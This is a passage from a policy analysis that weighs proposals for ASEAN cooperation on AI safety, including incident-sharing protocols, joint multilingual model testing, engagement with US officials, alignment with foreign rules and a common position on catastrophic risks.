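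A less ambitious option would be to add to DEFA, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects members to develop through later protocols. One protocol could require governments to tell their neighbours about serious AI incidents, starting with the members that are ready. This would probably take years, and economic officials would be in charge. Governments without AI specialists might also fail to notice incidents, so they would need training. But the requirement would give a clear purpose to the courses that partners already offer.

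Rafitrandi and Setiawan want ASEAN to learn from its payment links, which grew from agreements between pairs of countries. They apply the lesson to the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, but it could also suit AI testing. Singapore and Vietnam might test one model in English and Vietnamese, publish the method, and invite Thailand to add Thai. Such a project would need no consensus and little money. But payment links bring shops new customers from the start, while a safety test costs money and may embarrass a supplier the government wants to attract. Growth was slow even for payments, which had reached only about 105 million US dollars across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand by mid-2025. Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar were not among the five founders of the wider payment initiative, and the countries with the fewest specialists could be left out of testing in the same way.

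Cory wants American officials to meet regularly at working level with ASEAN's AI working group and share experience of how governments buy and use AI. He also proposes a competition to give researchers and companies in the region preferential access to American computing power, and clear guidance on when the United States might cut customers off. Sharing experience of government purchasing would do the most for safety. If a ministry in Manila found that a model gave dangerous medical advice in Filipino, it could warn other buyers and share the contract wording that made the supplier fix the fault.

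However, Cory also warns ASEAN against restrictive AI laws. He criticises a draft of Vietnam's law for requiring providers of general-purpose models to follow local standards and disclose training data. He has a point about rules that force companies to store data locally, which can raise costs without making a model safer. But disclosure duties are one of the few ways a government without its own laboratory can learn how a model was built or tested. ASEAN would lose useful leverage if it dropped them all in return for better access to American technology.

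The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* recommends making ASEAN's rules compatible with others, including the EU's AI Act, the American risk framework and international technical standards. About 97 percent of businesses in ASEAN are small or medium-sized, and few of them can afford to follow several sets of rules. This is probably the easiest reform to agree on because it helps trade. For the same reason, it could become another exercise in matching documents, where two countries use the same form to report a safety test but neither has anyone who can run the test.

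ASEAN would not need a treaty or a laboratory to adopt the common position on catastrophic risks that Chua and colleagues recommend. Critics could fairly object that Washington and Beijing would ignore it, just as the nuclear powers have put off ASEAN for three decades. The position would be harder to ignore if it included one modest request, such as to receive some of the warnings sent through the two countries' new channel for AI incidents. Both might still refuse, because a leaked warning about a model's weakness can help attackers, and eleven governments are more likely to leak it than two. ASEAN could address this concern by naming a single secure contact point, perhaps in Singapore, and asking only for what defenders need to know.
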